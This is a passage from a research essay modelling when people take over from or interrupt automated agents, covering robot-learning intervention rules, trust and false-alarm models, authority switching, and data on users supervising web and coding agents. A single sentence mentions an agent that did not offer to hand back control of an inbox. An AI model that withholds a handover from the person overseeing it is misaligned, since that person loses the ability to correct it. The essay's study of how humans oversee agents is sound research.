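The values in MILE come from the operator's own policy, so they describe what happens if the robot takes one step and someone as competent as the operator takes every later one. This assumption is odd when the operator decides not to take over, because the robot is then still in control.

As with the ideal controller in the corridor example, the assumption makes the gap zero at every step before the last, where the agent's expected action is worse by 0.8q. If the operator instead expects the agent to stay in control, the gap is the value of the operator having control from now on minus the value of the agent having it. Swamy and colleagues scored their robots this way. If the operator would avoid the hazard, this gap is the expected future harm, D.

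The table compares the two assumptions for q = 1, γ = 0.8, k = 0.4 and σ = 0.2. For simplicity, the operator never makes mistakes in choosing their own action.

| Steps to hazard | Operator acts after next step: takeover at this step | Taken over by now | Agent stays in control: takeover at this step | Taken over by now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 2% | 7% | 7% |
| 6 | 2% | 11% | 25% | 54% |
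| 3 | 2% | 17% | 71% | 96% |
| 2 | 2% | 19% | 88% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Both operators nearly always prevent the accident, so an observer could tell them apart by when they take over, but hardly by how often accidents happen. Under the first assumption, the 19% of takeovers that come before the last step are all random errors, and an operator who was certain the agent was safe would make them just as often. Under the second, most takeovers come at least six steps from the hazard, and they become rarer as soon as the operator's opinion of the agent improves.

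### Two rules with other continuation policies

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use a threshold to simulate operators. The operator intervenes with a high probability, typically 95%, if

Q_ref(s, operator's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ,

and with the remaining 5% otherwise. The values belong to a reference policy, which can be better than the operator's own. A passenger may recognise bad driving without being able to drive well, and this rule can represent that. But it also assumes that the reference policy acts after the next step, although neither the agent nor the operator may be capable of following it.

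In the corridor, an operator following this rule again intervenes only at the last step, except by error. With a 5% chance of error per step, an agent that does nothing wrong has a 99.4% chance of at least one intervention in 100 steps. The threshold also excludes small mistakes, however many the agent makes. If δ is 0.1 and each action is 0.05 worse than the operator's, the operator never has a reason to intervene.

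The *RLIF* learner gives a penalty of 1 to the step before each intervention and trains the agent to avoid penalties. With simulated operators, agents scored higher when interventions followed the threshold rule than when they came at random times. The average scores were 78 and 35 on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, and 104 and 67 for a walking robot. In tests with a human operator, a real robot arm learned to insert a peg with 100% success in six rounds, about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success in seven rounds. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not fully represent people. The real-robot tests show that people's interventions can train a robot, but this could be true if people followed any of several different rules.

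Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed a rule for a machine supervisor, which does see each proposed action before the agent carries it out. It hands control to a backup policy μ when

H(s, a) − H(s, μ) > η,

where H is the expected discounted chance of entering an unsafe state if μ acts from the next step on, and H(s, μ) is the same quantity if μ also chooses the present action. With η = 0 and exact values, the supervised agent is at least as safe as the backup policy would be from the same starting point.

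Comparing the two risks avoids pointless interventions. If an accident is already inevitable, both risks are high but their difference is zero, so the rule does not trigger an intervention. A rule based only on H(s, a) would keep intervening even though the backup could do nothing. The stop formula based on D also predicts an intervention here, because expected harm is highest when a collision is certain. An experimenter could test this by showing people a car with useless brakes skidding towards a wall and counting how many still press the button. I expect many would, if only because they can't be sure the brakes are useless.

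Waiting until the last safe moment is sensible when a machine has an immediate and reliable backup, but a less capable backup has to start sooner. If the backup μ needs three steps to turn the agent away, the difference in risk appears three steps before the hazard, because one more step forward would make the accident unavoidable. Small permitted risks can also add up. Wagener and colleagues prove that, if the risk estimates are conservative, the agent's total risk exceeds the backup's estimated risk by at most η/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a threshold η of 0.001 therefore permits up to 0.1 of additional risk.

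### Reaction delay

People also need time to react, which is a serious problem for a model that predicts takeovers at the last step. If the operator in the corridor needs one step to carry out a decision, a decision made right in front of the hazard comes too late. When the operator assumes they will act after the next step, the chance of a takeover in time falls from 98% to 19%. When the operator forecasts the agent's own behaviour throughout, the chance stays above 99%.

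An operator who knows about the delay would treat two steps from the hazard as the last chance to intervene. The gap then appears at that step, with a size of 0.64, and the chance of a takeover in time is 90%. A takeover slightly before the last step may therefore come from an operator who looks far ahead or from one who has learned to allow for the delay. Their behavior differs farther from the hazard, where only the operator who looks far ahead becomes gradually more likely to intervene.

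Delay can also cause a learner to penalize the wrong step if it always penalizes the step just before an intervention. Pronovost and colleagues tested this with delayed stops in lunar landings. The *RLIF* learner succeeded in 62% of landings without a delay, in 27% to 46% with delays of 4 to 20 steps, and in 1% with a delay of 32 steps. The results for delays of 4 to 20 steps are too uncertain to rank. At 50 steps a second, 32 steps take 0.64 seconds, which is not a slow reaction for a person. Pronovost and colleagues' own method, which keeps the agent close to its earlier policy, succeeded in at least 99% of landings at every delay.

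Logs record the state in which the operator gained control, but the operator decided to take over in an earlier one, when the value gap may have been quite different. Anyone fitting a value-gap model to logs can estimate this delay by matching each takeover with the gap a few steps earlier, trying different shifts, and choosing the one that predicts takeovers best.

### What people did while training a robot

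Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the value gap on human data. Eight participants, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. They watched two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs contain about 200,000 transitions, each one step of the robot.

For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy to a high standard and used its values to judge both the robot's actions and its situation. They first divided the value of the robot's action by the value of the best action. This ratio was nearly the same at takeovers as at other moments. They then measured progress as the change in the value of the robot's situation over several steps, V(s_t) − V(s_(t−w)), where w is the number of steps. Before takeovers, the value had typically stalled or fallen. Progress was lower before takeovers than at other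 times for every participant and every task.

The researchers turned this into a rule. The operator intervenes with one probability if progress over the last w steps is below a threshold δ, and with a lower probability otherwise. They chose a single w, between 1 and 32 steps, and a single δ for all participants and tasks. The table shows how well the rule predicted interventions in held-out data. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the rule predicted.

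| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Robot's action worse than the best one | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Stalled or falling progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress rule is clearly the best of the three and a useful improvement on the older rule, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted did not happen. If people intervened at 8.4% of moments, the rule predicted an intervention at about 29% of moments. It is still a poor guide to whether someone will intervene at any particular moment.

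In the ranking test mentioned earlier, six learning algorithms finished in the same order under a simulated operator with the progress rule as they did under real supervision by four participants on two of the tasks. If all orders were equally likely, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 720, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The older rule favoured an algorithm that imitates the operator's corrections, and random interventions favoured one that stores corrections as ordinary experience. However, two of the algorithms were versions of the researchers' own method, and the ranking doesn't show whether the simulated operator intervened at the right moments.

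### Why the one-step gap predicted so little

Part of the result follows from arithmetic. In these tasks the robot earns a reward only on success, so the value of a situation is roughly γ^n, where n is the number of steps to success under the reference policy. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot is 100 steps from success. Standing still for one step is worth 99% as much as the best action, and a step backwards is worth 98% as much. No single step looks bad, but after 30 steps of standing still the value is still 0.37, while a competent robot would have raised it to 0.49.

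The one-step gap is small because the values are calculated as if the reference policy takes over after the next step. If the operator expects a stuck robot to stay stuck, the gap between the operator's control and the robot's is large as soon as the operator forms that expectation. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test this kind of gap or include MILE in the comparison. Their data are evidence against rules that score one action as if good control will follow, but do not show whether people compare their own control with a forecast of the robot's.

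Reaction delay may explain some of the rest. If a participant intervened half a second after a bad action, the ratio at the moment of takeover would look normal, while a window of several steps would still include the damage. The researchers mention evidence that corrections lag behind the agent's behaviour. Repeating their comparison using the ratio from a few steps earlier would show how much of the progress rule's advantage comes from its use of recent steps.

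The reference values may also differ from the participants' own. By the reference values, the human action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, and 30% of the periods under human control moved the robot further from success. Some of the low-scoring corrections were presumably clumsy, but others may have followed a different plan, such as grasping an object from the left when the reference policy would grasp it from the right. A value function trained for one plan would then give a sensible takeover a low score, and it would also be wrong about when the robot was making progress towards the participant's goal.

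The setting also limits the conclusion. Participants were training a robot in a simulator, where a dropped object hurts nobody. They intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow, and if the researchers had asked them to do so, the importance of progress is partly a result of the instructions. A person watching a car approach a junction is also concerned about a collision. The progress rule would predict that person's interventions badly, because a car can make good progress towards its destination right up to the moment it crashes. In the corridor, if the goal lies beyond the hazard, the rule would not predict an intervention before the agent enters the hazard.

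### Stalled progress as a trigger or as evidence

Stalled progress might cause takeovers directly, because waiting is tedious or time is valuable. Operators might also learn something about the robot from it. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that their finding agrees with research on caregiving, in which people respond to a learner's ability over time rather than to isolated moments. On that reading, operators use the recent past to improve a forecast.

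Suppose the operator initially sees a 10% chance that the robot is permanently stuck. A robot that will succeed shows no visible progress in 70% of steps, because it is making fine adjustments, and a stuck robot never shows any. If these steps are independent, five steps without progress raise the estimated chance that it is stuck to 40%, and ten steps raise it to 80%. If a takeover would rescue a task worth 1 and carries a penalty of 0.5, the operator should leave the robot alone after five steps and take over after ten. A rule that expects a takeover after ten steps without progress would predict this well, even though the operator doesn't dislike waiting.

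Korkmaz and Bıyık suggest an extension of this kind, in which the operator updates a belief about the robot's actions while watching. It could also explain why people sometimes wait for a robot to get into difficulty before they take over. It would change nothing for the corridor as defined, because the safe and unsafe agents look alike until the last step.

The existing recordings could help separate the two explanations because they cover each robot's whole training. A pause is more likely to end in success late in training than early on. If people respond to what a pause implies about the robot's chance of success, an equally long pause should lead to fewer takeovers late in training, at least among participants who have noticed the improvement. If they simply dislike waiting, the number of takeovers per pause should stay about the same.

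## Operators of automated machinery: false alarms, switching costs and trust

Engineering psychologists, who study how people work with machines, were modelling overrides in cockpits and control rooms long before researchers used overrides to train robots. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, traces the idea of passing tasks back and forth between person and computer to the 1970s. In these settings, an override can cause an accident. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, review 38 failures. In one, icing disengaged an autopilot and the manual recovery failed. In another, the crew relied too much on the autopilot after a tiring flight. They also repeat Degani's observation, from a 2004 book, that people have caused disasters both by disengaging automation and then recovering badly or too slowly, and by leaving it engaged when it couldn't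 handle the situation.

The models so far mostly ignore the danger of taking over. In the stop formula based on expected harm, the operator loses nothing by stopping the agent. MILE includes an intervention cost, but it is fixed, regardless of whether the takeover goes well.

### When overriding pays

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a simple criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. It compares expected costs. The inputs are the probability of a failure, each watcher's chances of a miss and of a false alarm, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. If correct decisions cost nothing, each watcher's expected cost per decision is

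f × P(miss) × cost of a miss + (1 − f) × P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm,

where f is the probability of a failure.

In an invented example, a machine misses 20% of failures and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal cases, while a person misses 5% and gives a false alarm in 6%. A miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 2. If failures occur in 0.1% of cases, the expected cost per case is 0.04 for the machine and 0.12 for the person, so the machine should monitor. If they occur in 2% of cases, the expected costs are 0.42 and 0.22, so the person should monitor. The expected costs are equal when failures occur in about 0.66% of cases.

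An operator who already has a machine running and suspects a fault faces a slightly different choice, because the takeover may go wrong. Let L be the loss if a failure runs its course and k the intervention cost. Let r be the chance that the operator fails to prevent the loss after taking over from a faulty machine, and e the chance that the operator causes the same loss by taking over from a healthy one. Leaving the machine alone has an expected cost of fL. Overriding it has an expected cost of k + f·r·L + (1 − f)·e·L. Overriding is therefore cheaper when

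f > (e + k/L) / (1 − r + e).

With L = 100 and k = 1, an operator who never makes a mistake should override once the chance of a failure exceeds 1%. If e is 2% and r is 30%, the threshold rises to 4.2%. If there is so little time left that r is 90%, the threshold rises to 25%, and if r is 99%, overriding is never worthwhile.

In the corridor, the formula based on expected harm predicts that a stop becomes more likely with every step towards the hazard. But if a late takeover usually fails, a sensible operator's threshold for intervening rises over the same steps, and the chance of an override could fall just before the accident. Real operators may not reason this way, and someone who sees a crash coming may grab the controls anyway.

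### False alarms and rare failures

An operator can always miss fewer failures by overriding more readily. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that, without a limit or cost on false alarms, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. In its model, the evidence is a noisy number that is higher on average when there is an error. Suppose an error raises that average by two standard deviations. A checker who accepts false alarms in 1% of normal cases then misses 63% of errors. With the same ability to tell errors from normal cases, the checker misses 36% at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 12% at a rate of 20%.

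The TerMDP's bias b also allows for false alarms, but it gives no reason for them to be common or rare. Expected-value analysis does. The operator should override when the evidence is more likely under a failure than under normal operation by a factor of at least

[(1 − f) × cost of a false alarm] / [f × cost of a miss].

With the costs above, the evidence has to be 20 times as likely under a failure as under normal operation when f is 0.1%, but only about equally likely when f is 2%.

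In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), an operator who also has an alarm first uses Bayes' rule to update f, the probability of a failure, and then makes the same kind of cost comparison with the updated value. If f is 0.1% before the machine in the example sounds its alarm, it rises to 7.4% afterward. The operator should then act even if their own evidence is nearly four times as likely under normal operation as during a failure.

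*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives the example of a control room operator at a plant who receives an alert that a milk container is empty. The operator can either start cleaning the container or inspect it first. An unnecessary inspection costs 750 Israeli shekels, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040, so the operator should inspect only if the chance that it still holds milk is above 13%. If the operator also thinks the container is empty when the alert arrives, that chance is about 0.003%, so the operator should start cleaning. Cleaning is still the better choice when the operator suspects that the alert is false, because the alerts are much more reliable than the operator's own judgement and an unnecessary inspection is expensive. An operator who follows this reasoning cleans in both cases, so a record of the operator's actions would not show what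 the operator believed.

The acceptable rate of false alarms varies widely with the setting. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) compares lift doors with Auto GCAS, a system that takes over from a pilot to avoid hitting the ground. A false alarm in a lift may mean taking the stairs, so designers can tolerate many of them to avoid closing the doors on someone. An unnecessary Auto GCAS manoeuvre interrupts a mission, and pilots came to trust the system only because its designers kept such manoeuvres very rare. Auto GCAS overrides a person, but a person deciding whether to override a machine faces the same trade-off between unnecessary and missed interventions.

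Rare failures also make most overrides unnecessary, even for a good operator. If the person in the earlier example watches a system that fails in 0.1% of cases, about 98% of their overrides are false alarms. This is a problem for a learner based on the expected-harm formula, because it would treat each false alarm as evidence of danger.

### Trust, self-confidence and delay

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, object that Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion prescribes what an operator should do and doesn't reflect how people behave. Their model builds on decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a person decides by shifting attention between possible outcomes until one option is clearly ahead.

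They illustrate the theory with invented payoffs. Relying on the automation yields −500 if the automation has a fault and 500 if manual control has one. Manual control yields 200 and −200 in the same two cases. If the operator gives 60% of their attention to the possibility of an automation fault, the average payoff is 140 higher for manual control. But attention fluctuates, so the comparison may favour the automation at any given moment. The operator adds up these comparisons over time and acts only when the total is large enough.

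In the extended model, the operator has a belief about the capability of the automation and another about their own. While the operator can see how well the automation is doing, the first belief moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the truth at each step. Trust follows this belief with some lag and noise, and self-confidence follows the belief about manual control in the same way. The preference for automation, P, is trust minus self-confidence, which gives

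P(n) = (1 − s)·P(n − 1) + s·(believed capability of automation − believed capability of manual control) + noise.

The parameter s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new information replaces old. An operator using the automation switches to manual control when P falls below −θ, and switches back when P rises above θ. When P is between −θ and θ, the operator stays in the current mode.

Suppose the automation's capability is 1, the operator's is 0.7 and the operator knows both, so P is 0.3. A fault then cuts the automation's capability to 0.1. With Gao and Lee's values of s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, and no noise, the operator takes manual control three steps after the fault if their belief about the automation's capability moves halfway to the truth at each step. If the display is poor and the belief moves only a tenth of the way at each step, the operator takes control after 11 steps.

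The return to automatic control is slower. If engineers repair the fault after trust has settled at its new low level, the operator with the good display takes eight steps to switch back, although the automation is better immediately. This assumes that the operator can see how the automation would perform while it is switched off, which often isn't possible. When the operator can't see this, Gao and Lee assume that the operator's belief drifts slowly back to its initial value, and at the rate they use, the return takes about 170 steps. They suggest that this difference explains why trust recovered quickly in some earlier experiments and incompletely in others. Similarly, in the corridor, an operator who stops every run early can't find out that the agent has improved.

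Making an independent random choice at each step produces neither delay nor persistence. An operator with equal trust and self-confidence would then switch modes at about half of all steps. In Gao and Lee's model, the same operator would keep the current mode until noise pushed P past a threshold.

### The pasteurisation data

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant over three days. Each four-minute trial began under automatic control, which participants could switch off at any time. They had to produce as much juice as possible without burning or recycling it. Faults in automatic or manual control grew from trial to trial. Half of the conditions had a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and the others had unrelated noise.

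The researchers simulated 100 operators and compared the share of each trial that real and simulated operators spent in automatic control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four conditions. The researchers chose the parameters partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the model would predict a new group.

The effect of changing a parameter is more informative. The next table gives the fit for one condition, in which the sound was present and manual faults came first.

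| Change to the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| Very high threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |
| Trust and self-confidence follow beliefs without lag (s = 1) | 77% |
| Trust and self-confidence ignore beliefs (s = 0) | 38% |
| Faults almost impossible to perceive | 35% |

Most participants used automatic control for either all or none of a trial. Without a threshold, the simulated operators kept switching modes, which hardly any participants did. This is good evidence, at least for this task, against models in which people decide afresh at each step. In this condition, the threshold accounted for nearly all of the model's fit, and the lag in trust barely improved it, even though this inertia is central to Gao and Lee's theory.

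The model's predictions of trust and self-confidence varied in accuracy. In the condition with sound and manual faults first, its predictions correlated at 0.90 with participants' trust and 0.86 with their self-confidence. With noise instead of sound, the correlation for self-confidence was only 0.47, mainly because one participant's confidence collapsed when the fault began. Gao and Lee plot averages from six participants for the sound condition, so one unusual person can strongly affect the average.

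They also found that the share of simulated operators using automation follows a logistic curve in the difference between trust and self-confidence. When the two are equal, the curve puts 61% in automatic control. Individual operators rarely switch, but a modeller who saw only these shares might conclude that each operator makes a logistic choice at every step. To distinguish these two patterns, the modeller needs to follow individuals over time.

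### A threshold for switching authority

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) sets out the cost model behind the Flip-Team rule for takeovers that may fail. The operator and the agent both try to minimise the same total cost. It consists of how badly the system performs under whoever is in control, plus a penalty *h* each time the operator acts to change control and a penalty *a* each time the agent does.

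While the agent is in control, the pair has three sensible options. Let G be the expected future saving from having the operator in control. Relative to a free and certain handover, the options cost:

- leaving the agent in control: G
- an attempt by the operator alone, which succeeds with probability p: h + (1 − p)·G
- a handover that the agent also requests, which always succeeds: h + a

The operator's attempt is cheaper than leaving the agent in control if G is above h/p, and cheaper than a joint handover if G is below a/(1 − p). Both can be true only if

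p ≥ h / (h + a).

This is the simplest form of the threshold theorem, in which both charges grow the same way with the system's state. With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, p must be at least 0.6. At p = 0.7, the operator should act alone if G is between 0.43 and 0.67. If G is higher, the agent should also request the handover.

Banik and Hovakimyan interpret the threshold as the lowest p at which human intervention is worthwhile. I think the result is narrower. It gives the condition under which acting alone can beat both alternatives, one of which relies on the agent to ask for help when it should. If the agent never asks, a is in effect infinite and the threshold drops to zero. Summer Yue's agent, for instance, did not offer to hand over the inbox. In such cases, any p is sufficient if G is large enough.

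The published switching rule also seems wrong below the threshold. At p = 0.3, it leaves the agent in control until G reaches h/p, which is 1, but under the paper's own cost values, a joint handover has the lower cost once G exceeds h + a, which is 0.5.

The meaning of p is unclear too. Banik and Hovakimyan call it the override propensity, the likelihood that a person uses their authority when the agent hasn't asked for a handover. They say that trust, workload and the importance of the task influence it. But in their equations, p applies after the operator has already decided to take over, so it acts as the chance that the attempt succeeds. Their method for estimating p instead counts how often the operator chooses to override. If an operator always tries to override and succeeds half the time, the method would estimate p as 1, but the correct value for the equations would be 0.5.

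The estimate also doesn't account for whether there was any reason to intervene. One version updates p at every step, keeping a fixed share of the old estimate. If that share is 0.9 and the estimate starts at 0.7, 20 steps without an intervention reduce it to 0.09. Under the proposed decision rule, one should then not rely on this operator, who may have had no reason to intervene because the agent was working.

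Banik and Hovakimyan tested Flip-Team in a simulation of a small drone descending to a set height over 30 steps. The "human" was another automatic controller, with p fixed in advance at 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.4. Over 1,000 random starts, the average cost was 40.5 for Flip-Team, 43.2 with the "human" always in control and 45.6 with the agent always in control. These figures give reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion reports 35% and 47%. A simple rule that switched whenever the drone was too far from its target had an average cost of 55.3, higher than leaving either controller in charge throughout. The results support including a switching cost in the model, but no person took part, and calibrating p to real operators is left for future work.

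### Combining persistence with expected harm

These models don't explicitly represent the operator's forecast of what the agent will do. Expected-value analysis takes the probability of a failure as given. In the corridor, that probability is q, so the rule gives the same answer at every distance unless the costs change. Gao and Lee reduce the automation to a single capability, which they admit is hard to estimate for complex systems. In their model, trust stays high in the corridor because nothing fails before the hazard, so the operator has no reason to act. Banik and Hovakimyan include the agent's controller in their calculation of future costs but assume the operator knows it.

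We can supply the missing forecast by letting expected harm drive the preference. Let the preference for stopping, S, change according to

S(new) = (1 − s)·S(old) + s·(D − k),

with a stop when S exceeds a threshold. Nobody has fitted this combination to data, as far as I know, but it is easy to work out for the corridor. Set q = 1, γ = 0.8, k = 0.2 and the threshold to 0.2, leave out the noise, and start S at −0.2, its resting value when no harm is in sight. An operator without inertia (s = 1) stops the agent four steps from the hazard. With s = 0.5 the stop comes at three steps, and with s = 0.2 only at the last one. If the operator learns in advance that the agent now enters the hazard only one time in ten, D never exceeds 0.08 and no stop occurs.

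A late stop could therefore come from a high intervention cost or from slow deliberation. An experimenter could separate the two by varying how quickly expected harm rises. If cost alone explains the delay, people should intervene at about the same level of expected harm whether it rises quickly or slowly. If they deliberate slowly, they should intervene at a higher level when it rises quickly.

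## People supervising software agents

A pilot or a plant operator usually watches the machine run, but someone who gives a task to a language model agent can do other things while it browses, writes code or uses a computer, and may look at the work only when the agent has finished. If the agent made a mistake early, it may then have to repeat most of the task.

### When an agent should ask for a check

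In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate when an agent should pause and ask its user to check the work. They first watched eight people use existing agents on five tasks each. In all 40 trials the participants checked the result (confirmation). In 35 they searched the record of the agent's steps for a mistake, usually from the beginning (diagnosis), and in 33 they made a correction. The agent then normally repeated the work from the faulty step onward (redo).

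A later check leaves more to redo, because the agent has had more chances to make an error and has built more steps on it. If each step is right 90% of the time, a check after five steps leaves an average of 1.3 steps to redo, and a check after ten steps leaves 4.1. Checking every five steps leaves a total of 2.6 over the same ten steps. But every check takes the user's time, so checking after each step can be just as wasteful.

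Let V(i) be the expected remaining time once the user has verified the first i steps. If the next check comes after step j, then

V(i) = confirmation + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnosis of steps i+1 to m + correction + redo of steps m to j + V(m − 1)],

with the sum running over every step m from i+1 to j. The algorithm starts at the end of the task and works backwards, choosing the j that makes each V(i) smallest.

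Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a five-step task in which the steps have probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85 of being correct. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. They leave out correction time because the user has to correct every error no matter when they check.

With only the last step left, V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), which gives 1.53. With two steps left, checking once at the end is better, because it takes 2.39 units on average and checking after each step takes 3.06. Repeating the comparison back to the first step shows that it is best to check after steps 2 and 5, which takes an expected 7.5 units on top of the agent's first run. Checking only at the end takes 9.7 units, and checking every step takes 9.0. The first check comes early because the first two steps are the least reliable, and about half of all runs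 contain an error by then. If every step were 99% reliable, a single check at the end would be best.

In the main study, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images or played the cooking game Overcooked. They did each kind of task once with checks scheduled by the model and once with a check only at the end. The model's schedule reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 participants (81%) preferred it. It reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer when the error came late.

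Every run in this comparison contained an error, but at the accuracies the researchers gave the model, about a third of runs would contain none. Extra checks can only add time to those runs, so the average time saved in ordinary use would be smaller.

The model prescribes when software should request a check, but it doesn't predict when a person will stop an agent unprompted. It counts only lost time as harm and assumes that an error lasts until the user finds it. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks for high-stakes actions. These checks would have to come before the action, because redoing a step doesn't restore a permanently deleted file.

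### What people do with web agents

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* provides data on spontaneous overrides. Twenty people each completed 20 web tasks with an agent, ten set by the researchers and ten of their own choosing. The dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 runs with over 4,200 actions. The paper attributes 1,476 of these actions to the users, but its averages per task imply only about 500. The agent highlighted each proposed action on the page before carrying it out, so users had to predict only what would happen after that action.

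The researchers measured how often each person intervened, how much they did themselves, how late they stepped in and whether they handed control back. An algorithm then sorted the participants into four groups:

- Hands-off users rarely or never intervened.
- Takeover users intervened seldom and late, and tended to finish the task themselves.
- Hands-on users intervened often and alternated with the agent.
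- Collaborative users made short interventions, earlier in the task, and consistently returned control.

The researchers set the number of groups to four, and with 20 people the boundaries between them are probably not firm. Still, a single sensitivity α for everyone would describe these users badly. α is also hard to interpret for a hands-off user, who may tolerate harm, expect none or not be watching.

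Participants intervened because the agent had made an error, was stuck in a loop, was going against their preferences (including some they had never mentioned), or couldn't handle a difficult page, such as one with a captcha. On tasks they had already had to repeat, some also stopped it before it could make a mistake, especially an irreversible one.

These pre-emptive stops fit the expected-harm idea best. A user who intervenes after an error may be responding to the harm already done or to the harm they expect next. A captcha does no harm unless the constraint function c counts an unfinished task as harm. A wider definition of c lets the formula explain more interventions after the fact, but the formula then predicts less unless the modeller fixes c in advance.

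In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found similar reasons in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The developers stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. The autonomy they gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. Differences between people may therefore matter more than differences in what is at stake, although this measure describes how developers say they supervise, not when they intervene.

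### How well trained models predict interventions

The CowCorpus researchers also trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. They left out the hands-off group, whose data contained no interventions. Training raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma 27B, from 23.9% to 85.3%, and that of a smaller model from 18.3% to 81.7%. The improvement of "61.4–63.4%" that the paper reports is in percentage points.

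Users intervened at only 37 of the 251 test steps, so a program that always predicts no intervention is also right 85.3% of the time. The table therefore includes precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines the two.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts no intervention | 85.3% | – | 0% | 0 |
| Always predicts an intervention | 14.7% | 14.7% | 100% | 0.26 |
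| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 15.4% | 91.9% | 0.26 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 50.0% | 21.6% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and allowed to reason | 64.1% | 22.1% | 56.8% | 0.32 |

The trained Gemma found 8 of the 37 interventions and gave 8 false alarms. Before training, its accuracy was low because it predicted an intervention at nearly 90% of steps. Most of the improvement came from learning that interventions are rare. Gemini, which was not trained on the dataset, had a slightly higher F1 score, but the difference means little with so few interventions.

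None of these models estimates harm, so the scores don't test the expected-harm formula. Researchers could test it more directly by having a model estimate at each step what would happen if the agent continued, and checking whether that estimate improves the prediction of overrides.

The researchers also built a web agent that asked for help only when a trained model expected an intervention. Sixteen people gave it ratings 36.8% higher on average than the original agent had received. Models of this kind missed most interventions in the test, so users may have valued the smaller number of requests more than their timing.

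### Why experienced users interrupt more

Much larger numbers come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to approve everything in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything in advance in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users can also interrupt the agent during a turn, which lasts from when it starts working until it stops. New users interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.

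Anthropic suggests that users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users prevent bad actions by refusing approval, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and watch for trouble. Expecting less harm would not by itself explain this change, because it would lead people to approve more in advance but also to interrupt less.

Suppose the interruption rate depends only on whether the user has approved everything in advance, and full approval covers the same share of turns as of sessions. For this explanation to account for the overall rate rising from 5% to 9% as full approval goes from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with full approval and only 1% of the others. Comparing the two kinds of session would show whether the real gap is close to that large.

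Active monitoring also doesn't necessarily mean paying close attention to each action. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did this more often. They might still follow the general course of the work, but the survey gives little reason to think they examine each step more closely.

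Longer turns offer another explanation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that one instruction from a novice typically leads to about 5 agent actions, and one from an expert to about 12. If these figures applied to new and experienced Claude Code users, the chance of an interruption per action would fall from about 1.0% to 0.8%, even though the chance per turn nearly doubles. That would be consistent with a fall in expected harm. But the experts in this report are people who know the task's subject well, and they may be new to Claude Code.

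Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Users interrupt more often on complex tasks, where the agent is more likely to go wrong and a failure may waste more work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. The people with the most sessions in the interruption data tend to appear later in the period, so the effect of their experience is hard to separate from changes in the work and the agent.

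The experienced users may have differed from other users from the start. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who use the agent this heavily may always have interrupted it more. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions in which they ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Those who then gave up on the product would never appear among its experienced users.

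Within Anthropic, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 from August to December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The expected-harm formula predicts this decline if the employees noticed the improvement. A researcher would have to follow the same users over time and count interruptions per action on tasks of similar difficulty to determine which explanation is right for the wider group.

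### What people interrupt for

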